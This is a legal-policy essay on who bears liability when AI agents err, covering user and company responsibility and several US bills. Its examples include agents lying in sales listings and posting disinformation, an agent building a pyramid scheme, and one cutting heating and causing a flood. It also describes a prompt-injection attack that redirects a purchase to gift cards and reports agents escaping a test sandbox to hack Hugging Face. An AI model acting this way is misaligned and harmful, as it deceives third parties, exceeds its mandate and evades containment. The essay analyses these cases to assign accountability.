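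In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned whether manufacturers have enough control over learning machines to be responsible for what they do. He called this problem a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies it to AI agents. If neither the user nor the developer can predict what an agent will do, neither seems to have enough control to be responsible.

But a company can prevent a kind of error without predicting each instance of it. If it examines a million bookings and finds that 3,000 have the wrong date, it can add a check, while the user sees only one booking. Premise 3 requires the company to have better control over the design than the user, and unpredictable behaviour does not refute that.

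### Premise 4: standards, limits and approval

*Mind the Gaps* argues that when a machine replaces a person, people can reasonably expect it to be as safe as a person doing the same task. Schneier makes a similar point about a partnership between Visa and OpenAI on agents that make purchases. He asks why anyone would trust the system if Visa will not take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer does not want.

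British driving law supports this kind of trust with a standard of driving, an operating domain and official approval, but AI agents mostly lack all three.

Britain can compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent driver because it has a Highway Code and long experience of judging drivers. It has no similar code or experience for judging how an AI agent plans a birthday party. But many individual tasks do have standards. For example, a travel agent should enter the right name and date, and courts already judge professionals who do such work badly.

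The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require shopping agents to follow their users' instructions and expectations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Agents, and in effect the companies that provide them, would also have to use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. This standard is vague, but courts could make it more precise as they decide cases about common tasks. For a task like planning a birthday party, it may never become precise enough to justify a transfer of responsibility.

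The operating domain is harder to define. A car's self-driving mode can be restricted to motorways, but an agent may read any web page, whose text can change what the agent does. Limiting an agent's actions is easier than limiting what it reads. A shopping agent's domain might be refundable purchases of up to £200 from 500 approved shops, with a technical block on everything else. Many users would find this too restrictive, but they would know what they could rely on.

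No authority tests AI agents and publishes a list of those that people can safely leave unsupervised. Warner's bill would take a step in that direction. Companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the special interfaces that large platforms would have to provide. If a recognised body certified a company, the company would be presumed to be complying with its duties, though others could challenge that presumption. The bill does not appear to have become law. Even if it did, evidence that a company has the right safeguards would not show how often its agent makes mistakes.

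Proving reliability takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 bookings, a tester needs about 3,000 bookings without any serious errors. The result would apply only to similar bookings. Getting the same assurance for each of 1,000 kinds of task would take about 3 million error-free trials, so it is more realistic to begin by transferring responsibility for a few narrow tasks.

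Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Without an agreed standard and someone to check it, legislators have little basis for a broad immunity like the one planned for users-in-charge. The argument better supports a smaller change in compensation, which would let users recover their losses from execution errors if the company had said that the agent could do that kind of task unsupervised. The company would have little ground to object, since it made the claim to sell its product and customers believed it.

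### Separating the instruction from the execution

The user's side of the division includes the goal, any limits, the facts they supply and the access they knowingly give. The agent's side includes the plan, the choice of tools, what it tells other people and how it fills gaps in the request. A step the user did not mention should still count as part of the instruction if they knew about it, or if a sensible person would have realised the request called for it.

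*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a related distinction in Roman law, which applied to business that enslaved people carried out for their masters. A master who had ordered a particular deal was fully liable for it. If the enslaved person was instead managing a fund the master had entrusted to them, the master's liability for related business was limited to the value of the fund.

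A modern rule could make users fully liable for what they tell an agent to do, and liable for its other actions only up to the budget they give it. Someone who gave an agent £500 to organise a party could then lose at most £500 through its mistakes. The company providing the agent would have to cover the rest, or the loss would fall on a supplier such as the caterer.

### The user as the keeper of an animal

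A rival view compares the user to someone who keeps a dangerous animal. Krook discusses this comparison in relation to the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales. Under that Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it causes, even if they took every precaution. The keeper of an animal from an ordinary species is liable only if they knew it had characteristics that made the harm likely, or likely to be severe, and those characteristics are unusual for the species or appear only in particular circumstances.

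A keeper's liability can still be strict. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several horses escaped from their field after something frightened them, and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable even though they had not been careless.

The comparison has some appeal because users choose to put agents to work for their own benefit and know that agents sometimes misbehave. Strangers would also have an easier claim, since they would not need to prove carelessness. But Krook recognises that foreseeability limits this approach. A user may know that agents sometimes get prices wrong but have no reason to expect one to start a pyramid scheme.

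The comparison also leaves out the agent's operator, which can update every copy of the agent far faster than a breeder could change the temperament of every horse. Under the 1971 Act, an animal's keeper is usually whoever owns or possesses it. Many agents run on the operator's computers under settings the operator controls, so the operator resembles a keeper at least as closely as the user does.

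### Responsibility follows the instruction

Another view is that whoever instructs an AI agent should answer for what it does. The best-known recent statement of it came from Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026. Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody says, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan quotes him in the opinion article *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

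Hennis, summarising the Reuters report, adds that Ferguson resisted describing agents as actors that "break loose". Ferguson said that when companies had made such claims, later reviews of the audit trails showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions.

These conference remarks have no legal force. Hennis says Reuters understood them to be about the developers who instruct agents. They are therefore weak evidence that the FTC wants to hold ordinary users responsible. Within a week, news reports said the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hennis extends Ferguson's reasoning to businesses that deploy agents.

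Ferguson had previously defended a developer whose customers might misuse its product. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The agency later set the order aside. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC's original complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing, or that it knew or should have known that customers would use the tool unlawfully. Ferguson's dissent is consistent with his later remarks if the person who asks for a fake review is the one responsible for it.

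The instruction view works well when an agent follows someone's instructions, but less well when it does something nobody requested. In the original used-car example, neither the seller nor the developer told the agent to say that the car had not been in an accident.

A supporter of the instruction view could reply that the company also instructs the agent, by training it and by giving it standing directions that accompany each user's request. But if those count as instructions, the company is responsible for much of how the agent carries out the request, and the view becomes hard to distinguish from the four-premise argument.

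### "Book a good hotel"

The remaining sections apply the proposed rule to six cases. In each case, unless otherwise stated, the agent has met a suitable standard and the company sold it for unsupervised use on that kind of task.

A user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" for one night, and the agent reserves a non-refundable room for $1,400. Davis Wright Tremaine use a similar request to show that Warner's bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent makes an unauthorised or mistaken purchase.

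The user chose the city and the date, set no budget, and will normally have to pay the hotel. The company should reimburse the part of the price that a competent assistant would have known the user did not want to pay. If the user's last ten hotels cost between $180 and $260 a night, and a suitable room was available for $300, the company would owe the $1,100 difference. If the user usually stays in luxury hotels, the company would owe nothing, because the agent understood the request.

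The answer depends on what the agent could have learned about the user's expectations from earlier bookings or by asking. A user who had blocked the agent's access to their earlier bookings would have a weaker claim, although a price of $1,400 would still be reason for the agent to ask.

### Hidden text redirects a purchase

A user asks an AI agent to buy a particular coffee machine for up to £200. A shop's web page contains instructions for AI agents to buy gift cards instead, written in white text on a white background, and the agent follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because language models sometimes can't tell their user's instructions from other text.

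The attacker behind a malicious page is the main wrongdoer and may be guilty of fraud, but may be impossible to find. The company should then bear the loss rather than the user, because dealing with such a page is part of carrying out the task, just as avoiding a reckless driver is part of driving. The company could then try to recover the money from the attacker.

The user is responsible only for the original request, unless they could reasonably have seen the danger. If their browser had just warned them that the site was fraudulent and they sent the agent there anyway, they should bear some of the loss.

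Ordinary advertising is a harder case. Davis Wright Tremaine expect sellers to adapt their pages to influence agents, and think the line between legitimate persuasion and interference is hard to draw. If visible claims about quality lead an agent to pay £190 for a machine that another shop sells for £175, the agent has shopped badly, but people do the same, so the company should probably owe nothing.

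### The user switches off approvals

Suppose a user tells an agent to stop asking for permission, and it then pays the same £600 invoice twice. The user did not necessarily accept this risk by giving that instruction. In Britain, a person who engages an authorised self-driving feature stops being responsible for how the car drives.

Responsibility for the second payment should depend on what the company offered the setting for. If it recommended unsupervised use for paying bills, responsibility should move to the company, though the user would still answer for choosing which bills to pay. If the settings page clearly said that users should approve every payment, the user should bear the loss, because the company had not invited them to rely on the agent for that task.

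Some users might install unofficial software to remove approvals that the company had made compulsory. Like a driver who tampers with a car's sensors, they should bear any resulting loss.

Even when the user switched off the prompt against a clear recommendation, a court should ask whether the prompt would have prevented the loss. Suppose it would have read "Pay invoice 4471: £600?" without mentioning the earlier payment. Most users would have approved the payment, so switching off the prompt probably did not cause the loss.

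### A goal that invites deceit

A seller tells an agent, "Get the best price for my car, and don't let the accident put people off." The agent writes that the car has never been in an accident. This seller knew about the accident and came close to requesting the lie.

The seller should remain responsible for the deceit, and the buyer should keep a full claim against them. The seller may also be guilty of fraud if they intended the agent to mislead buyers. Krook considers a case straightforward when the user intends the crime, even if the AI carries it out.

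Krook also suggests that a user who intends one crime may be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. This goes further than English law, because the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foresight is evidence of an intention to assist a crime but is not enough by itself.

The company may share responsibility without relieving the seller of it. If its agent regularly turns hints into lies, a regulator could penalise the company for poor safeguards. A court might also make the company contribute to the buyer's compensation.

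Responsibility should depend mainly on whether the user wanted the deceit or asked for something that plainly required it. An ambitious goal alone is not enough to hold the user responsible. Krook repeats an example from IBM in which a user wants an agent to boost a social media account, and the agent posts disinformation because it attracts views. An honest human assistant would not take a request for more views as a request to lie, so responsibility for the disinformation should move to the company.

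### Sub-agents that the user could not see

Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material.

Under American copyright law, they argue, everyone might avoid liability. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying, and the user neither knew about the infringement nor could supervise it. The developer could rely on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about video recorders to argue that it supplies a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

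Under the proposed rule, the user remains responsible for the request and for what they do with the report. If they notice that it reproduces 30 pages of a competitor's paid research and publish it anyway, they should answer for that. Responsibility for creating the ScraperBots and for what they copied moves to the company, which designed the system that divides up the work.

Gabison and Xian start from the duty to choose and supervise an agent carefully. They argue that once an agent begins selecting other agents, the person who chose it is more likely to be liable for careless supervision than for a careless choice. But a person is not careless for failing to supervise something the product does not let them see.

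The outcome therefore depends on whether the user could see and stop the sub-agents. A screen that listed 200 of them by number would not be enough, because the user would also need to understand what they were doing. A business that designs its own team of agents can see much more of what they do than a consumer can, and should bear more responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang would also examine a system's safety features as evidence of whether the people behind it had taken enough care. In this example, a court might ask whether CreatorBot had any way to check that a source allowed copying.

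### An unasked act that would be a crime if a person intended it

Krook describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has hired people online and built a pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent cannot legally have a guilty mind. Krook concludes that all three would avoid criminal liability. The people the agent hired might also avoid liability if they did not know what they were involved in.

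A similar problem arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that existing hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases, Zweifel-Keegan reports. The main federal statute, for example, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer.

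OpenAI was testing its own agents, so there was no separate user to move responsibility from. In the pyramid scheme, there was a user who made a vague and greedy request, but that is not a crime, and a court should not convict them for what the agent did without their knowledge. They should still have to return any money they received. Responsibility for compensating the remaining losses and answering to a regulator should move to the company.

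Criminal intent cannot be transferred to the company in the same way, because nobody there intended the scheme. Britain's driving law does not solve this problem, since it does not count offences that depend on intention as traffic infractions. An equivalent rule for AI agents would therefore exclude most fraud.

Legislators would instead have to prohibit the result directly, for example by requiring companies to prevent their agents from breaking into other people's computers. Krook proposes making developers strictly liable when their systems cause public harm or systemic risks, and users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The rule for users could be harsh, because a particular person may be unable to detect a risk that is generally well known.

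The user's criminal liability depends on what they knew and when. A user who understands that the system is running a pyramid scheme and lets it continue for another week because the money is good has chosen to defraud people, unlike one who shuts it down as soon as they discover it.

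## Which company should answer: developer, platform operator or deployer

Responsibility for an agent's execution can be transferred from the user only if someone else takes it on. With a product like Dots, the choice is easy because one company trains the model and runs the agent. Other agents involve a separate developer, platform operator and deployer, and each can blame the other two.

Suppose a property firm uses an AI agent to look after an empty office building. It rents the agent from a start-up, which built it on a large developer's model. The firm tells the agent to cut energy costs. One freezing weekend the agent turns the heating off, the pipes burst, and water ruins $100,000 of stock in the bookshop next door.

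All three companies made mistakes. The developer knew that its model sometimes pursued cost targets too literally and had not fixed it. The start-up let the agent control the heating without setting a minimum temperature. The property firm ignored a low-temperature warning on Saturday. A court finds the developer 30 per cent at fault, the start-up 50 per cent and the property firm 20 per cent.

### Three ways to assign liability

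**One named company.** Legislators could require a single company to answer for each agent, as British driving law does with the authorised self-driving entity. If that company were the start-up, it would pay the bookshop the full $100,000 and then try to recover part of it from the other two companies. The bookshop would know whom to claim from and a regulator whom to penalise. In Britain, though, the named company answers to the regulator while an insurer pays the victim, so copying the British system in full would also require compulsory insurance.

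The platform operator is usually the best company to hold responsible. It sets the agent's tools and permissions and can stop the agent. It may not be able to retrain the model, but it can choose a different one or decline to sell the agent for work that the model does badly. Without a test of financial strength, however, a large company could make a subsidiary with no money the platform operator.

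Under joint and several liability, the bookshop could claim the full $100,000 from any of the three companies, which would then settle their shares among themselves. This protects the victim well but can be hard on a company only slightly at fault. The property firm, for example, might have to pay everything and then pursue the two technology companies for $80,000.

Under **liability by fault**, each company would pay only for its own share. This is the fairest result between the companies, but the bookshop would have to prove a separate case against each one, and the developer would hold much of the evidence against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for others to establish liability when harm occurs.

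The differences matter most when one company cannot pay.

| Design | All three companies can pay | The start-up is bankrupt and uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| One named company (the start-up) | The start-up pays $100,000 and may recover up to $50,000 from the others | The bookshop gets little or nothing |
| Joint liability | The bookshop collects $100,000 from whichever company it chooses | The bookshop still gets $100,000. If the other two split the loss in proportion to their fault, the developer bears $60,000 and the property firm $40,000 |
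| Liability by fault | The developer pays $30,000, the start-up $50,000 and the property firm $20,000 | The bookshop gets $50,000 |

Legislators could also combine these designs. The operator could pay compensation first, with the other companies jointly liable if it cannot. Criminal punishment should depend on each company's own fault, because it would be wrong to convict the property firm for the developer's mistake.

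### The American debate

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing law would work better than new rules, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm, Eastland adds, and both the developer and the person using a model influence what it does. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the gaps in the law are especially serious for model developers.

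Several members of Congress and a campaign group have proposed legislation to fill these gaps. They disagree about which company should be liable and whether the victim should have to prove fault.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, by Senators Durbin and Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican, would treat AI systems as products. Durbin introduced it as *S. 2937* on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would give an injured person four grounds for suing a developer:

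- careless design;
- inadequate instructions or warnings;
- failure of the product to match an express promise about it;
- a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. "Harm" includes financial loss, which the EU's product liability rules do not cover. "Design" includes unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not escape liability just by showing that it never intended its model to act as it did.

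A claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The bookshop might point to a version of the model with better training on conflicting goals. If the bookshop could not identify the exact fault, a court could still infer a defect, provided that defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and other causes did not fully explain it. This would partly solve the problem of evidence that only the developer holds.

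The bill has no separate category for platform operators. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so the start-up would probably count as a developer too. A "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates a system for personal or commercial purposes, which includes private users as well as the property firm. Deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. The bill would give ordinary users some protection, although other laws could still make them liable.

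If the bookshop sued everyone under the bill, the property firm could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it. The court would have to dismiss it if the developer was part of the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, and the firm had not modified or misused the agent. Ignoring a temperature warning is neither modification nor misuse. The bookshop might still be able to sue the firm for negligence under state law.

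If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the property firm could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. The firm would have a right to recover the money from the developer, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company.

When both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. This rule is confusing because joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole loss, whereas under a fault-based design each company is liable only for its portion. Congress would need to choose between the two.

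The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a person's rights under the bill or "unreasonably" limit a developer's or deployer's liability. A user who lost $3,000 because of a defective agent could use this rule to challenge a $240 liability limit. Courts would have to decide which limits are reasonable.

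Bexis (2025), writing on a drug and medical device law blog, objects that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths even though no court had yet held a company liable. Bexis also notes that the bill omits a separate claim for manufacturing defects, in which one item differs from the intended design. That omission probably matters less for software, because copies of a model are normally identical.

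### Strict liability for developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Under the bill, the bookshop could claim from the model's developer without proving it was careless.

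The draft would make it easier for victims to choose whom to sue, but the developer may know less than anyone else about how its model is used. In the flood, the start-up decided to give the agent control of the heating. A developer that had to pay for this mistake would need a right to recover the start-up's share. Otherwise, the most careless company might pay nothing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a much narrower model bill for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. The Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defines a catastrophe as any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

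- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The model bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are capable of causing such harm. If several developers contributed to such a model, the victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. Deployers, end users and universities would be exempt. A developer could not shift its losses to them by contract, or defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

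The Institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which American law imposes strict liability because the danger remains even when people take care. The comparison is reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but has little relevance to most agents' mistakes. The flood caused $100,000 of damage, one ten-thousandth of the property threshold.

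For smaller losses, the Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), is probably more useful. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and allow joint liability among the companies that supply an AI system. The Institute argues that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or correct the underlying model.

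### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It concerns agents that break into computers and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, describes two rules:

- An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
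- A developer would face both kinds of liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

"Operator" here appears to include users. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

The bill therefore assigns liability by fault. The "should have known" test for developers is strict for a criminal offence because it is close to ordinary negligence. It would allow prosecution even when nobody at the company intended hacking, but it might also expose engineers to prison for a mistake. Murphy has said executives could face prison if their products cause damage.

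### Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would mainly give shopping agents access to large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, users could authorise an agent to shop, manage accounts and handle content for them, and platforms would have to accept it on the same terms as the user. The agent would use a separate interface, so the platform could check its security and cut off access if necessary.

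In return, agent providers would accept duties that users could not waive. They would have to register, act with care, follow instructions, protect users' data, avoid conflicts of interest and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records. They could not use the data for advertising. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a provider from the register or seek penalties, possibly calculated per affected user.

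None of these duties determines who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase, and the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user. The Commission might penalise the provider whose agent booked the unwanted $1,400 hotel room, but the user could still have to pay the hotel. Existing rules on unauthorised payments offer only limited help, because the user did authorise the agent. A clause requiring providers to reimburse losses caused by their own breaches would fill much of this gap.

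### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would answer | Must the victim or prosecutor prove fault? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer first; the deployer if it changed or misused the system, or if the developer cannot answer | Not for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in September 2025; sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | No | Draft released in October 2026 |
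| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Frontier developers, jointly | No | Model text published in July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The operator and the developer, each for its own fault | Yes | Announced in October 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act | The agent provider, to the Federal Trade Commission | Depends on the duty | Introduced in July 2026; sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |

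Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it. None of the proposals appears to have become law as of December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

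### The Hugging Face incident: no outside user

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and no deployer was involved, so OpenAI would have to answer under all three designs. The difficulty is what a prosecutor or claimant would have to prove.

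In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the law professor Paul Ohm observes that if reports of the hacks said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like a criminal indictment. But no employee told the agents to attack anyone, so intent would be hard to prove. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the federal hacking law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thinks the companies' position weakens with each incident, because only the first company could honestly say it was surprised.

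Kajunju's point is a good reason to expect better precautions, but knowing that something could happen again is different from intending it. The Hawley-Murphy bill would address this by punishing a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions against a danger it should have recognised.

A civil claim would be easier because Hugging Face would not have to prove intent. It might argue that OpenAI had been careless in isolating the agents, though under strict liability it would not have to prove carelessness either. LaCasse reports that Ohm has proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

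The AI LEAD Act would fit this incident poorly. Its rules on defective products cover products that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a company has not normally sold or distributed a model it is still testing. Legislators who want to cover accidents in testing would have to make developers responsible from the moment they start running an agent.

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes another response, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives proposed within days of OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down a model immediately. This regulatory duty might limit the damage from a future incident, but it would not compensate the victim.

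### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer then cannot see what the model is doing or switch it off. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers cannot regain control of weights once they are public.

If the property firm downloaded such a model and built its own agent, there would be no start-up to blame. The firm would set the agent's permissions and safeguards, so it should take the operator's responsibility. A hobbyist who did the same at home would also remain responsible, though this may seem harsh, because the argument for moving responsibility away from users depends on a company having told them that they can leave the agent unsupervised.

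Deciding what the developer should answer for is harder. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill would make the developer strictly liable, for five years after a model's release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions of the model. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress consider strict liability for malicious uses of published or stolen weights, or a duty to keep weights secure.

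The AI LEAD Act would protect a developer from strict liability if a substantial modification alone caused the harm. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. Developers know that some people will remove a published model's safeguards, so they might struggle to use this defence.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, 葉 reports. They argue that these models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. For a developer that earns nothing from people who download its model, five years of liability could have an effect similar to a ban. Limiting the rule to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute does, means developers face little liability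 risk from most open-weight releases.

### Companies that cannot pay and deployers that change the system

A small company can cause a loss far larger than everything it owns. Joint liability protects the victim by making the other companies pay what the small company cannot. The AI LEAD Act instead makes the deployer liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

This could be costly for American businesses that use foreign models. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers, but they might still not pay a judgment. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, could not be made to pay for a defect, an American business using one of its models might owe the full amount even though it had no part in training the model. Compulsory insurance for operators would spread such losses more fairly,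 if insurers would sell it at a price small companies could afford.

A deployer that changes an agent should answer for the results of the change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that liability is hard to divide among the many parties that influence an AI system, and that the AI LEAD Act is meant to address this by covering deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system. Under the Act, a change would have to be deliberate, go beyond what the developer authorised or could reasonably anticipate, and alter the system's purpose, function, design or use.

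The property firm would not meet this definition by choosing a polite tone for the agent's emails, but it probably would if it connected an agent sold only for answering tenants' questions to the heating. Lowering the minimum temperature from 10 degrees to 2 is a less clear case. If the start-up provided that setting, it presumably expected customers to use it and might remain responsible for allowing such a dangerous value. Under the bill, a change that only reduces a risk does not count, so a deployer would not increase its liability by adding a temperature alarm.

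### The case against developer liability

Opponents mainly worry that liability will slow American AI development. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call reports that at the Senate hearing on rogue agents, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised the need to keep up with China.

In a reply published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors say the bill would hold companies accountable for their choices without stopping them from innovating. Neither side's claim shows how large the effect would be. The bill would also apply to foreign developers that sell in the United States, which weakens the argument about competition in the US market. But a Chinese company that made most of its sales at home would still avoid much of the cost.

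Another objection is that developers cannot control how other people use their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed protecting developers from some civil claims when trained professionals use their tools, unless the developer was reckless. Her office warned of "unbounded legal risk", according to NBC News. This is a good argument when a lawyer reads an AI system's draft before sending it to a client, because the lawyer has the skill and opportunity to correct it. It is much weaker when an agent acts before any professional sees its work. Legislators could also limit developers' risk by capping strict liability, as Germany does for vehicle keepers.

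OpenAI has supported Illinois bill SB 3444. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit lawsuits over "critical harms" if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Those harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill could therefore protect a developer that was careless but not reckless. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses similar thresholds, but would make developers pay for harm on that scale even if they had been careful.

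Supporters of strict liability reply that someone always bears the losses from an accident, and that it should be the company that created the risk. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking large revenues from AI. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case, at least for harms that result from building systems with unpredictable abilities and hard-to-control behaviour.

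This reply is convincing when the model itself causes the harm, but less so for the burst pipes, where the start-up and the property firm were together 70 per cent at fault. The developer should not bear the final cost of their mistakes merely because it is the richest company involved. If it has to pay the bookshop in full first, the law should give it a practical way to recover the other two companies' $70,000 share.

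## How the allocation of liability changes incentives for alignment

Liability rules determine who pays for an accident and affect how much companies and users spend on preventing one. With AI agents, some of that money goes to alignment, which here means making an agent pursue what its user intends, within limits that protect other people.

Kolt treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, but neither damages nor bonuses can motivate an AI agent. Damages can only influence the developer, the platform operator and the user.

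Liability does not distinguish between misalignment and incompetence. A claim can arise when an agent lies in an advertisement to get a better price or when it misreads a date. A company could also reduce claims without improving alignment, for example by stopping its agent from posting advertisements, which would leave the model just as willing to lie.

### Care by two parties

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Gabison and Xian apply this idea to AI agents. The economist Steven Shavell later showed in a 1980 paper that negligence and strict liability can both make people take proper care, but only strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity they do. Wagner summarises Shavell's paper in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*.

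Suppose one kind of failure costs $10,000 and happens in 4 per cent of an agent's tasks. The developer can cut the risk to 1 per cent by spending $50 a task on better training and testing. The user can halve whatever risk remains by checking the work, which takes $150 worth of time.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 4% | $400 | $400 |
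| User only | $150 | 2% | $200 | $350 |
| Developer only | $50 | 1% | $100 | $150 |
| Both | $200 | 0.5% | $50 | $250 |

The cheapest outcome is for the developer to take care and the user not to check. Once the developer has taken care, checking costs $150 and prevents only $50 of expected loss.

Suppose an AI agent causes an expected loss of $400 per task, and the developer could reduce that loss by $300 by spending $50 to make the agent safer. If the user bears the loss and cannot tell a safe agent from a risky one, the developer gains nothing by spending the $50. The user then spends $150 on checking, which prevents $200 of the loss, so the total cost is $350. If the developer bears the loss instead, it spends the $50 and the user does not check. The remaining loss is $100, so the total cost is $150 per task, which is $200 less than when the user is liable.

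### Cheap checks and contributory fault

Now suppose the agent produces a clear summary that the user can check for $20. If both parties take care, the total falls to $120: $50 for the developer's work, $20 for the check and $50 of expected loss. Neither simple rule achieves this. Under user liability, the user checks but the developer does nothing, so the total is $220. Under developer liability, the developer takes care but the user doesn't check, so the total stays at $150. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention.

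A contributory-fault defence can solve this problem. The developer pays for failures unless the user skipped a check that a reasonable person would have made. A user who skips the $20 check now faces an expected loss of $100, so checking is worthwhile. The developer remains liable for failures that a careful user misses, and still saves money by spending $50.

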